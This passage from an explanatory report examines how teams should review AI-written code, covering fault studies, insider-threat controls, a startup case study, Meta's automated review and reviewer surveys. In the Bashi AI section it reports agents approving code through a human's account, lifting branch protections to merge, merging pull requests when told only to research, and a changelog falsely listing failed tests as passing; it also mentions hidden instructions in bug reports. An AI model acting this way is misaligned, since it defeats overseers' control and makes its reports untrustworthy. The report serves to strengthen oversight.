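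Other 2026 research is more favorable to the agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* traced bug fixes back to the commits that introduced the bugs, and found that agents' pull requests had introduced them about as often as people's, or less often. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, a census of 180 million repositories, checked which commit had last changed a file before a person fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had written that commit only a third as often as its overall share of commits would predict.

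The census counted only the bugs that people fixed, but Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to agents' changes were opened by the same agent that made the change. If that pattern holds more widely, the census missed most of the repairs to AI-written code. The better-controlled studies suggest that AI-written code in open source has needed somewhat more fixing than people's code, with large differences between products.

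### The same task for people and models

Experiments can avoid differences in task choice by giving people and models the same work. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed function bodies from real projects and had agents write new ones. They kept only the versions that passed the project's existing tests. Then they had an agent do a further task twice, starting once from the human code and once from the AI-written code.

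The later task usually succeeded less often on AI-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points, although it did as well or better on that code in four of the 16 combinations of model and test set. In 454 cases the task succeeded on only one version, which was the human one 64.3% of the time. Standard measures of complexity did not explain the gap. The clearest differences were in how the code checked its input and handled errors, which a reviewer can easily overlook when every test passes. The experiment does not show whether people would have the same trouble building on AI-written code, and the models it used, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are no longer new.

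In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in November. They collected 212 real tasks in which a person's solution had been added to the project and was found to contain a fault, typically about three months later. Eleven models attempted the original tasks without hints about the fault. The best, Claude Opus 5, completed the task and avoided the fault in 24.5% of cases, and the average across all eleven was 14.8%.

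These low figures don't show that the models are worse than colleagues, because the researchers chose only cases where the people who wrote and accepted the original change had missed the fault. Claude Opus 5 avoided about a quarter of those faults, though it may have introduced others that the tests did not cover. The result mainly counts against the hope that newer models would need no review.

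### Mistakes that read well

Even if AI-written code had the same number of faults as a colleague's, its faults might be harder to find. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues that people go wrong in many ways, including slips, overload, overconfidence and misapplied rules, and that a reviewer can often catch the mistakes by thinking differently. A language model generates what is likely to come next, so its code tends to look right even when it is wrong.

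Spinellis also raises the problem that human sponsors may sincerely believe they understand the code when they don't. A programmer who doesn't understand a codebase usually can't write a working change to it, so human authorship used to provide some evidence of understanding. Someone who receives a change from an AI and sees it pass the tests hasn't had to show that understanding. The colleague view relies on sponsors to vouch for their changes, and an honest but mistaken sponsor weakens it more than a lazy one, because nothing in the mistaken sponsor's answers will alert the reviewer.

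Spinellis bases this on general psychology, not on an experiment with code review. One of the findings, that people overestimate how well they can explain things, comes from a study of devices such as can openers and sewing machines. The same plausibly happens with code, but the size of the effect is unknown.

A reviewer also knows a colleague's usual mistakes and can ask about the reasons behind them, whereas AI tools have "no memory", as even Discourse's tech lead concedes. Reviewers can partly learn which mistakes a product tends to make. In Kraishan's data, for instance, 3.3% of Claude Code's pull requests contained something that looked like a hardcoded credential, compared with 0.5% of Codex's. But the next model release may make that knowledge out of date.

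A model can also repeat the same mistake in thousands of projects at once, where many reviewers may find it equally convincing, whereas a colleague's misconception usually stays in the codebases they work on. If the mistake creates a vulnerability, attackers who discover it have many targets.

One task in the November experiment shows what a shared mistake might look like. The models had to change the order of steps in a Python library that builds classes. Users often gave the library a generator, a sequence that a program can read only once. With the steps reordered, the library read the generator twice and found nothing the second time. The fix takes one line, yet all eleven models missed it. This could still be coincidence, because with success rates so low, all eleven would fail about one task in six even if their failures were unrelated. So far, the worry about shared errors is based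 more on reasoning than on measurement.

Shared errors also have an advantage. Once somebody identifies a mistake that a model makes often, one automated check can catch it in every project that adopts the check, whereas few people would write a tool to catch one colleague's bad habit.

### What tests and specifications can carry

Supporters of the colleague view reply that teams should not depend on an author's memory, because people forget their reasons and change jobs. A team can record what the code must do and why in a specification, and tests can check the required behavior after everyone involved has left.

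The November experiment gives this reply some support. When the researchers described the fault to five of the models, the models fixed it in 91.2% of cases on average. They could mostly write the right code, but did not detect that it was needed.

The testing tool pytest had a fault of this kind. A contributor changed it to recognize a virtual environment (a private copy of Python and its packages) by looking for Python's standard marker file, which conda, a popular package manager, did not create. The change passed review, and 23 days later users reported that pytest was collecting test files from their installed packages. A test that includes a conda environment would stop any later author, human or AI, from making the same mistake.

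Tests of this kind usually check for faults that have already happened or that somebody foresaw. Asking a model to think about unstated edge cases raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 18.4% to 31.6% and Claude Opus 5's from 24.5% to 32.5%, but both scored far higher when told about the fault.

The tests can themselves be wrong, especially if an AI writes them too. In a codebase written entirely by AI, *Between the Commits* (2026) found errors in the new tests in 7.6% of the cases where Claude generated code, and errors in the code itself in 3.8%. Those are only eight and four instances, but an agent that misunderstands a requirement may repeat the mistake in both the code and its test, and the test will pass. A reviewer who treats the AI like a colleague therefore has reason to read the tests at least as closely as the code, and to compare them with what the team wanted.

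Some important context fits in a single sentence. A contributor to the networking library aiohttp fixed a connection fault by making the program treat closing a connection like releasing it for reuse. A later change had to separate the two again. Claude Opus 5 made the same mistake when given the original task. A test or a comment recording why the two operations differ might have prevented both mistakes.

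## The case for treating the AI as an insider with limited authority

Even trusted colleagues aren't allowed to do everything alone. An accountant can prepare a large payment, but someone else has to release it, no matter how good the accountant is. Many software teams likewise require a second person to approve every engineer's changes, including those of senior engineers. Supporters of the insider view want the same arrangement for coding agents. An agent would get real access and real work, but it could not act alone where one error or betrayal would do serious damage.

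The stranger and colleague views are mainly about how closely to read the code. The insider view is also about how much damage an author could do if a reviewer missed something, and it relies on permissions and records as well as on reading.

### Why trusted people face limits

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Defining Insider Threats* describes an insider threat as the danger that someone will use authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. That covers an engineer who sells customer data, one who falls for a fake login page and one who deletes a database by mistake. The same precautions limit the damage in all three cases. They also apply to people with excellent records, because an attack can follow years of helpful work, as the xz backdoor did.

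This definition suits coding agents because it doesn't require deciding whether software can have intentions. AI developers have disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while booking classes for its user. Researchers who work on AI control prepare for models that may deliberately work against their users, but ordinary mistakes are reason enough to treat agents as insiders.

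Guidance on insider threats has been slow to include AI agents. CISA revised its main guide in September 2026, but according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new material on AI covers people who use AI to deceive employees. It does not cover agents working inside the organization. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-security company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that AI agents now count as insiders too. He added that when an action comes from a legitimate account, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a stolen password.

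The Australian Signals Directorate gives more specific advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies want organizations to manage agents within their existing security rules, but warn that controls designed for people do not always work for agents.

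### Four controls and a coding agent

Separation of duties is the rule that no single person may both make and approve a change. SLSA, an industry standard for protecting software against tampering before it reaches users, applies this rule to code. At Level 4 of its Source requirements, two trusted people must review every change to a protected branch, so that nobody can alter the software alone.

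A 2025 draft of the SLSA standard defined a trusted person as a human, so under that definition an agent cannot be one of the two trusted people who must agree to a change. If an engineer directs an agent, reads the result and vouches for it, only one more person has to review it. If an agent picked its own task and nobody has vouched for the code, two people would have to review it. An agent's change could therefore need more human attention than a colleague's, even if the code were just as good.

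Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. An agent fixing a date format needs the code and a way to run the tests, but not customer records or the keys used to put new versions online.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the danger with an agent that installs software updates and has permission to change almost any file on a company's devices. A malicious employee asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both. The employee has no authority to delete those logs, but the agent's permissions allow it. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a user with little access gets a program with more access to act for them. Hidden instructions in a bug report could exploit a coding agent in the same way. Narrow permissions limit the harm even if the model follows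 those instructions.

However, least privilege protects less in programming than in most office work, because merged code runs with the product's permissions, not the agent's. An agent that has never had access to the customer database can still write a feature that reads the whole database once the feature is deployed. Tight permissions make the agent safer while it works, but the code it writes still needs to be reviewed.

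Logging lets an organization reconstruct what happened. The agencies recommend recording each agent's actions, its use of tools and any change to its permissions. Agents should not be able to edit those logs, and a person should review any request to delete them.

Revocation means taking access away. Organizations usually revoke employees' access when they change jobs or leave, and one of the 22 practices in the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* covers departure procedures. Agents' access can end much sooner. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, and extra rights that the organization withdraws as soon as a subtask is finished.

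Even with all these controls, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice would keep agents away from code that handles logins or payments. Companies where AI writes most of the code are unlikely to be following it, so they depend much more on the controls working.

### Microsoft's position

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, is the best-known current advocate of the insider view. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) argues that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control, not because models are "necessarily malicious". Engineers cannot trace a model's behavior to particular lines of code, as they can with traditional software, yet companies are giving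 models sensitive data and letting them take important actions.

Nadella's central proposal is to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The company that makes a model supplies the intelligence, while the organization that uses it decides what the model may access and do. Those controls must be outside the model, following a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions.

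Several of the essay's seven principles bear directly on code review. No model should be the sole verifier of its own work. Every meaningful action should leave tamper-proof evidence that people can read, and investigators should be able to reconstruct an outcome without relying on the model's own account. An authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Nadella also wants models to show their reasoning, but considers this insufficient because nobody yet knows how to make those explanations reliably faithful.

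In November, Nadella repeated the argument to an audience at an Australian bank. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports the call for every agent to have its own identity, permissions and audit trail. Neely adds that a brilliant analyst does not automatically get signing rights over the company's money, because ability and authority are separate. By the same reasoning, a model's high score on a programming test is a reason to give it harder tasks, but not by itself a reason to let it merge code.

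On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the models it develops itself. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page document is meant to guide their development from 2027 and keep people in meaningful control. THE Journal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that the draft requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

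The draft only describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave, while Nadella's essay is about restricting what models can access and recording what they do. A model that reliably followed the draft would need fewer restrictions, but the insider approach is meant to limit the damage when a model doesn't behave as intended.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in this position. In *Beware of double agents*, from November 2025, Microsoft's security chief, Charlie Bell, compared an agent's ID to an employee's badge and promoted a Microsoft product that issues such IDs. The advice may still be sound, since government agencies recommend much the same. Bell also urged organizations to treat AI "as a teammate, not a threat". A team can work with an agent as it would with a colleague while still restricting it as an insider.

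### What happened at Bashi AI

Bashi AI, a London startup, shows how a company can formally have separation of duties without anyone being able to tell whether it worked. The company builds software that helps lenders analyze borrowers' confidential financial documents. It was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a company protects its clients' data, and wanted to show that someone other than the author had approved each change.

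Adam Manji was the technical lead on a team with two software engineers, and he directed many Claude Code sessions at once. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) compares GitHub's records with the saved transcripts of those sessions. The team merged 786 pull requests between July 21 and October 16, 2026, and Manji links 657 of them to agents through explicit marks or other evidence.

The agents had no GitHub accounts of their own. Manji's sessions used Manji's account, which could open pull requests, approve them, merge them and change the branch protection rules. One session examined the engineers' pull requests, checked that the tests had passed and submitted approvals. Another ran the merges.

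From October 3, the rules for the main branch stayed on without interruption. Each merge needed a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's. The team merged 263 pull requests under these rules, not counting routine updates by a bot, and every one met both conditions. The approvals came from the following accounts.

| Only valid approval came from | Pull request came from | Merges |
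|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account | Manji's account | 185 |
| An engineer's account | An engineer's account | 7 |
| Manji's account, operated by an agent | An engineer's account, with signs of agent work | 57 |
| Manji's account, operated by an agent | An engineer's account, without such signs | 14 |

In the last two rows, an agent submitted the only approval for 71 merges (27%). GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by the technical lead. In 57 of those cases, an agent had also worked on the code, so agents may have done both the coding and the review, even though the record shows one person checking another's work.

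Manji may have made many of those decisions. Some of the approvals passed on a decision Manji had already made, while Manji had left others to sessions told to review the code critically. Neither Manji nor GitHub recorded which were which. By October 16, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the version that customers use.

The other 192 approvals came from engineers' accounts, but people may not have read all of that code closely either. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer then checked their findings and decided what to post. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, so could not check how those approvals were submitted.

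Manji examined how the 71 changes were approved, not how many faults they contained, so the study does not show that the changes were bad. It covers one small company, and the rules were fully in force for only two weeks. Manji also managed both engineers and directed many of the agents in the study. The case shows that a complete set of approvals can hide who made the decision, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

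### When the agent can change the rules

Agents at Bashi had also switched the protection off before October 3. On September 25, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another lifted it and, with its helpers, merged nine pull requests before restoring it. On September 29, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later.

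Later that week, the team recorded an emergency while it fixed a security problem, and scripts lifted the rule for individual merges. Some of these exceptions were therefore deliberate company decisions rather than agents evading control. But every change to the protection rules that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session. The account that let agents approve code also let them suspend the approval rule, which least privilege should prevent.

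Written instructions were a weak substitute for permissions. On August 19, an agent that had been told only to research a question and report back merged two pull requests, then submitted a new one to replace another. The team learned of this from a routine search, not from the agent's report. Over the following weeks, the team wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents. Technical mechanisms fully enforced only three of them, and 35 existed only as text.

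A different problem arose on October 14, when an agent merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds. The pull requests formed a stack, in which each change builds on the one below, and the agent merged them into working branches that the protection rules did not cover. The previous merge had changed each of the lower six before the agent merged it, so its approval applied to an earlier version. Tests on the new versions started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges.

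No rule had been broken, and the tests later passed. The combined change then went through the normal gate, with a new approval from an engineer, before it entered the main branch. The gate worked where the team had put it, but the history outside it was misleading, since it showed seven merges by the technical lead, six of them with outdated approvals.

### An account is not a decision-maker

Merge gates generally rely on the assumption that each account stands for a person, so if two accounts are involved, two people must have agreed. That no longer follows once agents can use people's accounts. Like the merge logs that Chung and Hassan studied, GitHub's record of an approval identifies the account but not who decided.

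GitHub applies separation of duties to its own coding agent. As Manji notes, the person who asked the agent for a change cannot supply the required approval, so someone else has to review the code. Otherwise one person could request a change and approve it alone, with the agent appearing in the record as a second party. When an agent instead opens a pull request through its user's account, a rule requiring approval from a different account has the same effect.

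GitHub's rule would not have solved the problem at Bashi. The 71 pull requests came from the engineers' accounts, and the approvals came from the lead's. On the record, the right person had approved each change, but it was unclear whether that person or an agent had used the account.

Stricter settings would not have been enough either. *Requirements Mapping* lists five GitHub settings that SLSA's tool for checking projects looks for as evidence of two-party review. Bashi used three of them, which require pull requests, require at least one approval, and cancel approvals when the code changes. It did not use the other two, which require approval of the latest update and approval from a "code owner", meaning someone the project has named as responsible for that part of the code. Even with all five, an agent logged in as a code owner could have supplied a valid approval.

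Teams therefore have to separate the accounts first. Manji recommends giving agents their own identities, naming only people as code owners and requiring a code owner's approval. Agents could still comment on code and submit reviews, but their approvals would not meet that requirement. Only people could change the protection rules, and they would have to approve changes through an account that no agent can operate. Whether or not an AI reviewer's approval should ever count, the record should at least show that an AI gave it.

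These measures can't establish that the person who clicked the button understood the change. Bashi also found that conditions attached to an approval can get lost. Just after the study period, an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and both were merged without the fix. A reviewer with a condition should request changes and approve only after the author meets it.

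Separate accounts take little effort compared with reading every line twice, but Bashi still had not introduced them three days after the study ended. Sharing the lead's account was convenient, and all the visible checks were passing.

### How an agent differs from an employee

An earlier version of SLSA's *Source requirements* lists later audits, incident response and deterrence as benefits of tying every change to a particular actor. Audits and incident response work for agents too, but deterrence does not, because penalties have no effect on a model. Records may still deter a careless sponsor if they identify the sponsor as well as the agent.

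Dismissing an AI agent also removes less than firing a dishonest employee, whose judgment and habits leave with them. If a company revokes one agent's credentials and starts a new session with the same model, the new agent will probably have the same weaknesses. To prevent a repeat, the company has to change the model, its instructions or its permissions. Changing permissions is usually the most dependable option, since the company can test directly whether a restriction works.

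Separation of duties may be weaker with agents. Two employees who conspire have to trust each other and both risk punishment, but two sessions of one model can make the same mistake without conspiring because they share the same training. Having one session write code and another approve it therefore doesn't ensure independent judgment. Using a variety of models, as Nadella has called for, partly addresses this problem, as does requiring a person to approve the code.

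An organization can apply least privilege more strictly to an agent than to any employee. Few engineers could work if their access expired every hour or if they had to ask for each file they wanted to open, but an agent can. A team can also run an agent in a copy of the system with no access to the internet or customer data. An employee might take such limits as an accusation, a problem that does not arise with agents.

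Agents' actions are also easier to record in full than an engineer's. Capturing every command an engineer typed would be intrusive and would still miss most of the engineer's thinking. Claude Code had saved transcripts of about 2,240 sessions at Bashi, so Manji could reconstruct events there and identify which session had issued a particular command. Few companies could trace an employee's work that way.

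But Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days, so none survived from the first eight weeks of the project. Some records were also wrong. On October 1, a script misread the test results and merged four changes that had not passed, and the team's change log, which agents helped to write, listed all four as passing. Manji found the error by checking GitHub's own record of each test. This is a practical reason to keep the evidence where agents cannot write to it.

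A complete log can also be too long to use. The Australian guidance warns that agents' logs are often huge, repetitive and poorly organized, and that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. At Bashi, the merges on October 14 were over before anyone could have read the first entry and intervened. For actions that are hard to undo, requiring a person's approval first is safer than relying on a log that someone reads afterward.

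## The case for setting scrutiny by the change and not the author

A deleted customer database is equally hard to restore whether an agent, a new hire or the chief engineer deleted it. Supporters of risk-based review conclude that a team should look first at the change itself when deciding how closely to review it. A change needs close reading if a fault in it could do damage that is serious or hard to undo, or if the tests would probably miss the fault. A harmless, reversible and well-tested change needs little attention, even when it comes from a stranger's agent.

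### Expected loss

The expected loss from a change is the chance that a fault in it gets past the automated checks, multiplied by the damage the fault would do. Good tests lower the chance. If the change is easy to undo, the damage is usually smaller because the fault is live for less time, though undoing a faulty login change does not recover data already stolen.

Suppose three changes reach a company's reviewers on the same morning. An unknown outsider's agent has corrected a page of documentation. An employee has used an agent to reorganize the billing code without changing what it does. A senior engineer has changed how the login page checks passwords, writing every line by hand. The figures below are invented.

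| Change | Author | Chance of a fault | Cost of a fault | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation fix | Outsider's agent | 10% | $50 | $5 |
| Refactor | Employee with an agent | 5% | $4,000 | $200 |
| Login change | Senior engineer | 2% | $200,000 | $4,000 |

A reviewer who set scrutiny by the author would read the documentation fix most closely and the login change least. Ranking the changes by expected loss reverses that order, and that ranking would hold even if the assumptions were far off. The documentation fix would cost only $50 even if it were certain to be wrong. The login change would rank below the refactor only if the senior engineer's chance of a fault were under 0.1%.

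The same figures suggest how much review is worth paying for. If a careful reading costs $100 and catches half of all faults, it saves an average of $2.50 on the documentation fix, $100 on the refactor and $2,000 on the login change. A second, equally good reader of the login change would save another $1,000.

The author still affects the expected loss, because AI-written and human-written changes may differ in their chance of a fault. Suppose AI authorship multiplies that chance by 1.6, close to the gap in later fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found within the same projects. If an agent had written the login change, its expected loss would be $6,400 instead of $4,000. The extra $2,400 is twelve times the expected loss from the refactor. If a person had written the documentation fix, its expected loss would be about $3 instead of $5. A team therefore loses almost nothing by ignoring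 who wrote a minor change, but has some reason to ask who wrote a dangerous one.

Teams rarely know these probabilities and costs, so they need substitutes. *Assay* (2026) proposes a risk score between 0 and 1 for each module (a separate part of a program). Half of the score depends on how many commits changed the module in the past 90 days, capped at 20, and half on how many other modules rely on it, capped at 10. A module with five recent commits and eight other modules relying on it scores 0.525.

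That score and the share of the codebase that a change could affect determine the required checks, regardless of who wrote the change. At the lowest level, the changed modules must pass their tests. At the second, every module the change could affect must also pass. The third adds automated scans and a deliberately critical review, and the fourth requires a person's approval.

### Risk-based review at Meta

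Meta already uses a form of risk-based review on a large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that can approve changes without a human reviewer. Each developer at Meta was producing 51% more changes than a year earlier, mostly because of AI agents, and reviewers were getting to a smaller share of them within a day.

Most AI-written changes from Meta's automated tools go through three filters. The first excludes some code outright, including code covered by US financial-reporting law. The second is a statistical model that estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident in the live product. The third is a language model that checks the code for danger signs, such as a way around the login. A change that passes all three merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. The rest go to human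 reviewers.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the incident rate. RADAR handles changes that were safer to begin with, so these rates do not prove that skipping human review was harmless. Meta later raised the risk limit from the safest quarter of changes to the safest half. Adams and colleagues saw no sign of more harm, but they give only overall rates, not separate rates from before and after the limit was raised.

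RADAR also takes the author into account. It first sorts changes by whether a person or a program wrote them, then applies a stricter limit to people's changes. By default, a person's change can merge ahead of human review only if it is among the safest 5%. For Meta's main AI tool, the limit is the safest 20%, or the safest 50% when the tool is following instructions with a strong safety record. The limits probably differ because the tool does narrow, repetitive jobs, such as removing unused code, so Meta can predict its next change better than an engineer's.

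### How reviewers rate different kinds of change

Reviewers' answers suggest they care about both the change and the author. Rahman and colleagues asked their 239 respondents how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed automated checks. Respondents rated eight types of change twice, first as a person's work and then as AI-written. The table shows five of these types.

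| Type of change | Would probably accept: human | Would probably accept: AI | Rated AI lower | Rated both the same | Rated AI higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% | 120 | 86 | 33 |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% | 81 | 119 | 39 |
| Refactor | 52.3% | 19.7% | 146 | 72 | 21 |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% | 95 | 126 | 18 |
| Login or other security code | 8.4% | 5.4% | 41 | 187 | 11 |

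The type of change mattered more than the author. For human-written code, willingness fell by 77 percentage points between documentation and security code, while the widest gap between human and AI authors was less than 33 points. Rahman and colleagues warn that even those gaps are upper limits, because the question about AI emphasized human explanation more and always came second, which may have lowered the AI ratings. Neither problem affects the 77-point drop, which compares human ratings only with each other.

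Most respondents rated human and AI security code the same because hardly any of them would accept such a change from anyone without further explanation. The author mattered most for refactors, perhaps because a refactor is supposed to leave the program's behavior unchanged. Tests can check this only for the behavior they cover, so the reviewer has to rely on the author for the rest.

Rahman and colleagues asked for one new team rule for handling AI-written changes. Of the 171 respondents who gave usable answers, 57 wanted evidence suited to the type of change. One, for example, wanted a note on how to reverse a database change. Another 26 wanted risky changes sent to particular people, such as whoever is responsible for the login code. But these were rules for AI-written work, and 63 respondents wanted limits on where AI was acceptable at all. When asked separately about contributors' effort,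 only 22 of 128 argued for the same standards whichever tool the author had used. Many reviewers seem to want risk-based rules in addition to author-based ones.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

A dispute at Amazon involved both rules based on the author and rules based on the change. After outages on the company's shopping site in early March 2026, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. The reported rule would have set scrutiny by the engineer's rank and use of AI. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts that report, which cited an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. An internal briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes, among other factors.

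Amazon denied that it had added a new approval requirement for engineers who work with AI tools. It said only one of the incidents had involved such tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said the Financial Times had since corrected some of its original claims.

The denial left questions open because the Financial Times had seen two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the first version listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting. The public evidence does not show whether the removal was a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment.

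Other internal documents describe a rule that depends on which system is being changed, not who wrote the code. According to NDTV, which cites Business Insider, Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems whose failure directly affects customers. Engineers had to document each change, use automated reliability checks and have two people review the change. The reported rule is compatible with Amazon's denial because it makes no exception for code written by hand.

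If Amazon's account is right, extra checks on AI-written code would not have prevented these outages. Closer review of critical systems might have caught some of the faults, but only if Amazon had enforced it. According to the documents, a change that went live without the formal approval process caused the March 5 outage, which led to a reported 6.3 million lost orders.

### When the risk label is wrong

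*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests risk-based review, with "fast lanes" for low-risk changes and stricter lanes for core parts of a program, but warns that a dangerous change mislabeled as low-risk could skip the rigorous review it needs. Its example of a change for the strict lane is a refactor of the database structure behind a login system. Someone who saw only the word "refactor" might send it to the fast lane.

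Statistical scores make such mistakes too. Adams and colleagues give an example in which Meta's model flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change is then 13.5 times as likely as an unflagged one to cause an incident, which makes the score very useful for deciding where reviewers should spend their time. But the model would still miss 40% of the changes that cause incidents.

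Simple formulas have more obvious gaps. A password-checking module that nobody has changed for three months and that only two other modules use would score 0.1 under *Assay*'s formula, although a fault there could expose every account. The size of a change can also mislead. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examines whether size and file types can predict how many comments and reviews a change will attract. Such predictions can help a team plan its reviewers' time, but a one-line login change may take a minute to read and still be more dangerous than a much larger change.

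Documentation can also cause harm. Amazon says an outdated wiki page contributed to one of its outages because an AI tool drew on the page and an engineer trusted the result. The instruction files that coding agents load are also plain text, and a wrong sentence in one can affect every later change those agents make. A rule that lets all text files through with little review would miss these risks, so a team has to consider how people and programs use a file as well as its type.

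### Many small changes

Small expected losses can add up over many changes. In the invented example, 800 documentation fixes carry the same expected loss as the login change. Agents can produce that many changes, so Meta caps how many each set of instructions can generate, at between 10 and 2,000 a day. At the highest cap, a fault rate of one in a thousand would still mean two faulty changes a day.

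A large change can also be split across several pull requests. For example, one adds an unused setting that turns off a password check, another lets administrators reach the setting, and a third turns it on by default while tidying a list of options. Each looks minor by itself. Reviewers rightly ask for small changes because they are easier to read, and respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a companion paper from the same survey, put particular weight on limited size when the author was an AI. But if a team scores each pull request separately, an author who splits the work finely enough may never trigger a close review.

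The remedy is to review the combined effect of the changes, as Bashi did when its seven stacked pull requests reached the main branch together. This is harder when the pieces arrive weeks apart or from different agents, because reviewers may not realize they belong together.

### When intent is in doubt

Estimates of expected loss usually assume that faults are accidental, but an attacker can choose a change that looks safe. The attacker behind the xz backdoor hid malicious code in files that appeared to be test data. Meta includes added tests in its list of safe changes, although it does not let its AI tool merge changes to the testing setup without human oversight. A low risk score gives reviewers little reassurance when they have reason to doubt an author's motives, because the author may have designed the change to score low.

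When an AI agent writes a change, reviewers also have to consider what the agent read. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the security of AI coding tools, notes that the origin and integrity of this material directly affect the security of the resulting software. Suppose two agents submit similar login changes, one after reading only the company's own files and the other after reading bug reports from the public. A fault would do the same damage in either change, but an outsider had a better chance to influence the second. The code alone may not reveal that difference, so the reviewer needs to know what each agent read.

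## What reviewers say they do and what the records show

In a survey, most reviewers said they hold AI-written code to a higher standard than a person's code. GitHub's records only partly support this. Within the same projects, people take part in reviewing agents' pull requests about as often as human ones, but they leave less feedback. Experiments that changed only the label saying who wrote the code have given mixed results.

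### What 239 reviewers said

The most detailed account of reviewers' standards is the survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues. They published it as two papers. One is mainly about which changes deserve a reviewer's time, and the other, *Plausible Is Not Enough*, is about what reviewers need before they approve a change. Because the same people answered both sets of questions, agreement between the papers is not independent confirmation.

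Rahman and colleagues emailed developers who had left review comments in AIDev projects, contacted others from 182 established open-source projects, and advertised on LinkedIn. The respondents came from 31 countries. About 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests, and nearly half had reviewed more than 40.

Respondents answered matching questions about pull requests by human developers and about those generated mainly by AI.

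| Response | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they can reason through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve despite a remaining doubt, and document it | 19.8% | 5.5% |
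| Block approval until the doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Of the respondents, 64.9% gave AI-written pull requests a lower initial trust rating than human-written ones, 24.3% rated both the same, and 10.9% rated the AI-written ones higher. The typical drop was one step on the scale, and it was no smaller among experienced developers. When approving AI-written code, 61.1% said they required more evidence, and 27.6% said they required about the same amount.

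In answer to the question about remaining doubt, 43.9% of respondents said they would hold up an AI-written change when they could not verify part of it in the time available, even though they thought that part was probably fine.

Respondents chose about three ways of verifying complicated logic whether the code was written by a human or an AI, but their choices differed. While 70.9% would ask a human author for clarification, 50.0% would ask the person who had prompted the AI. For AI-written code, more would run or inspect tests (65.0%, up from 52.1%) and more would rewrite some of the logic themselves to check it (20.5%, up from 11.1%). Although respondents were more likely to use tests on AI-written code, they were less likely to regard passing tests as sufficient. These answers are consistent, because a test can help a reviewer investigate a change without covering the case that matters.

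These answers resemble how a maintainer treats a stranger, but the survey did not ask about human strangers for comparison. For human-written pull requests, 77.9% of respondents said the author's track record influenced their trust, so many probably had in mind someone whose work they knew. Some of the gap between human and AI authors may therefore come from familiarity. A third set of questions, about a competent-looking pull request from an unknown person, would have helped separate the effect of familiarity from that of AI authorship.

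For AI-written pull requests, 57.5% of respondents said they considered the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, while 32.3% considered the tool's reputation. If it were unclear who owned the change, 29.3% would stop and ask for more information, twice the share for human-written code. Nearly half would stop over missing or weak tests, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Reviewers seem to want a human sponsor they can judge, and the open-source policies similarly call for one.

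The order of the questions may have exaggerated the differences, as with the ratings by type of change, especially since both versions appeared on the same page. The question about what made AI-written pull requests harder to approve was also leading, but 67 of the 225 people who answered it did not describe them as harder.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

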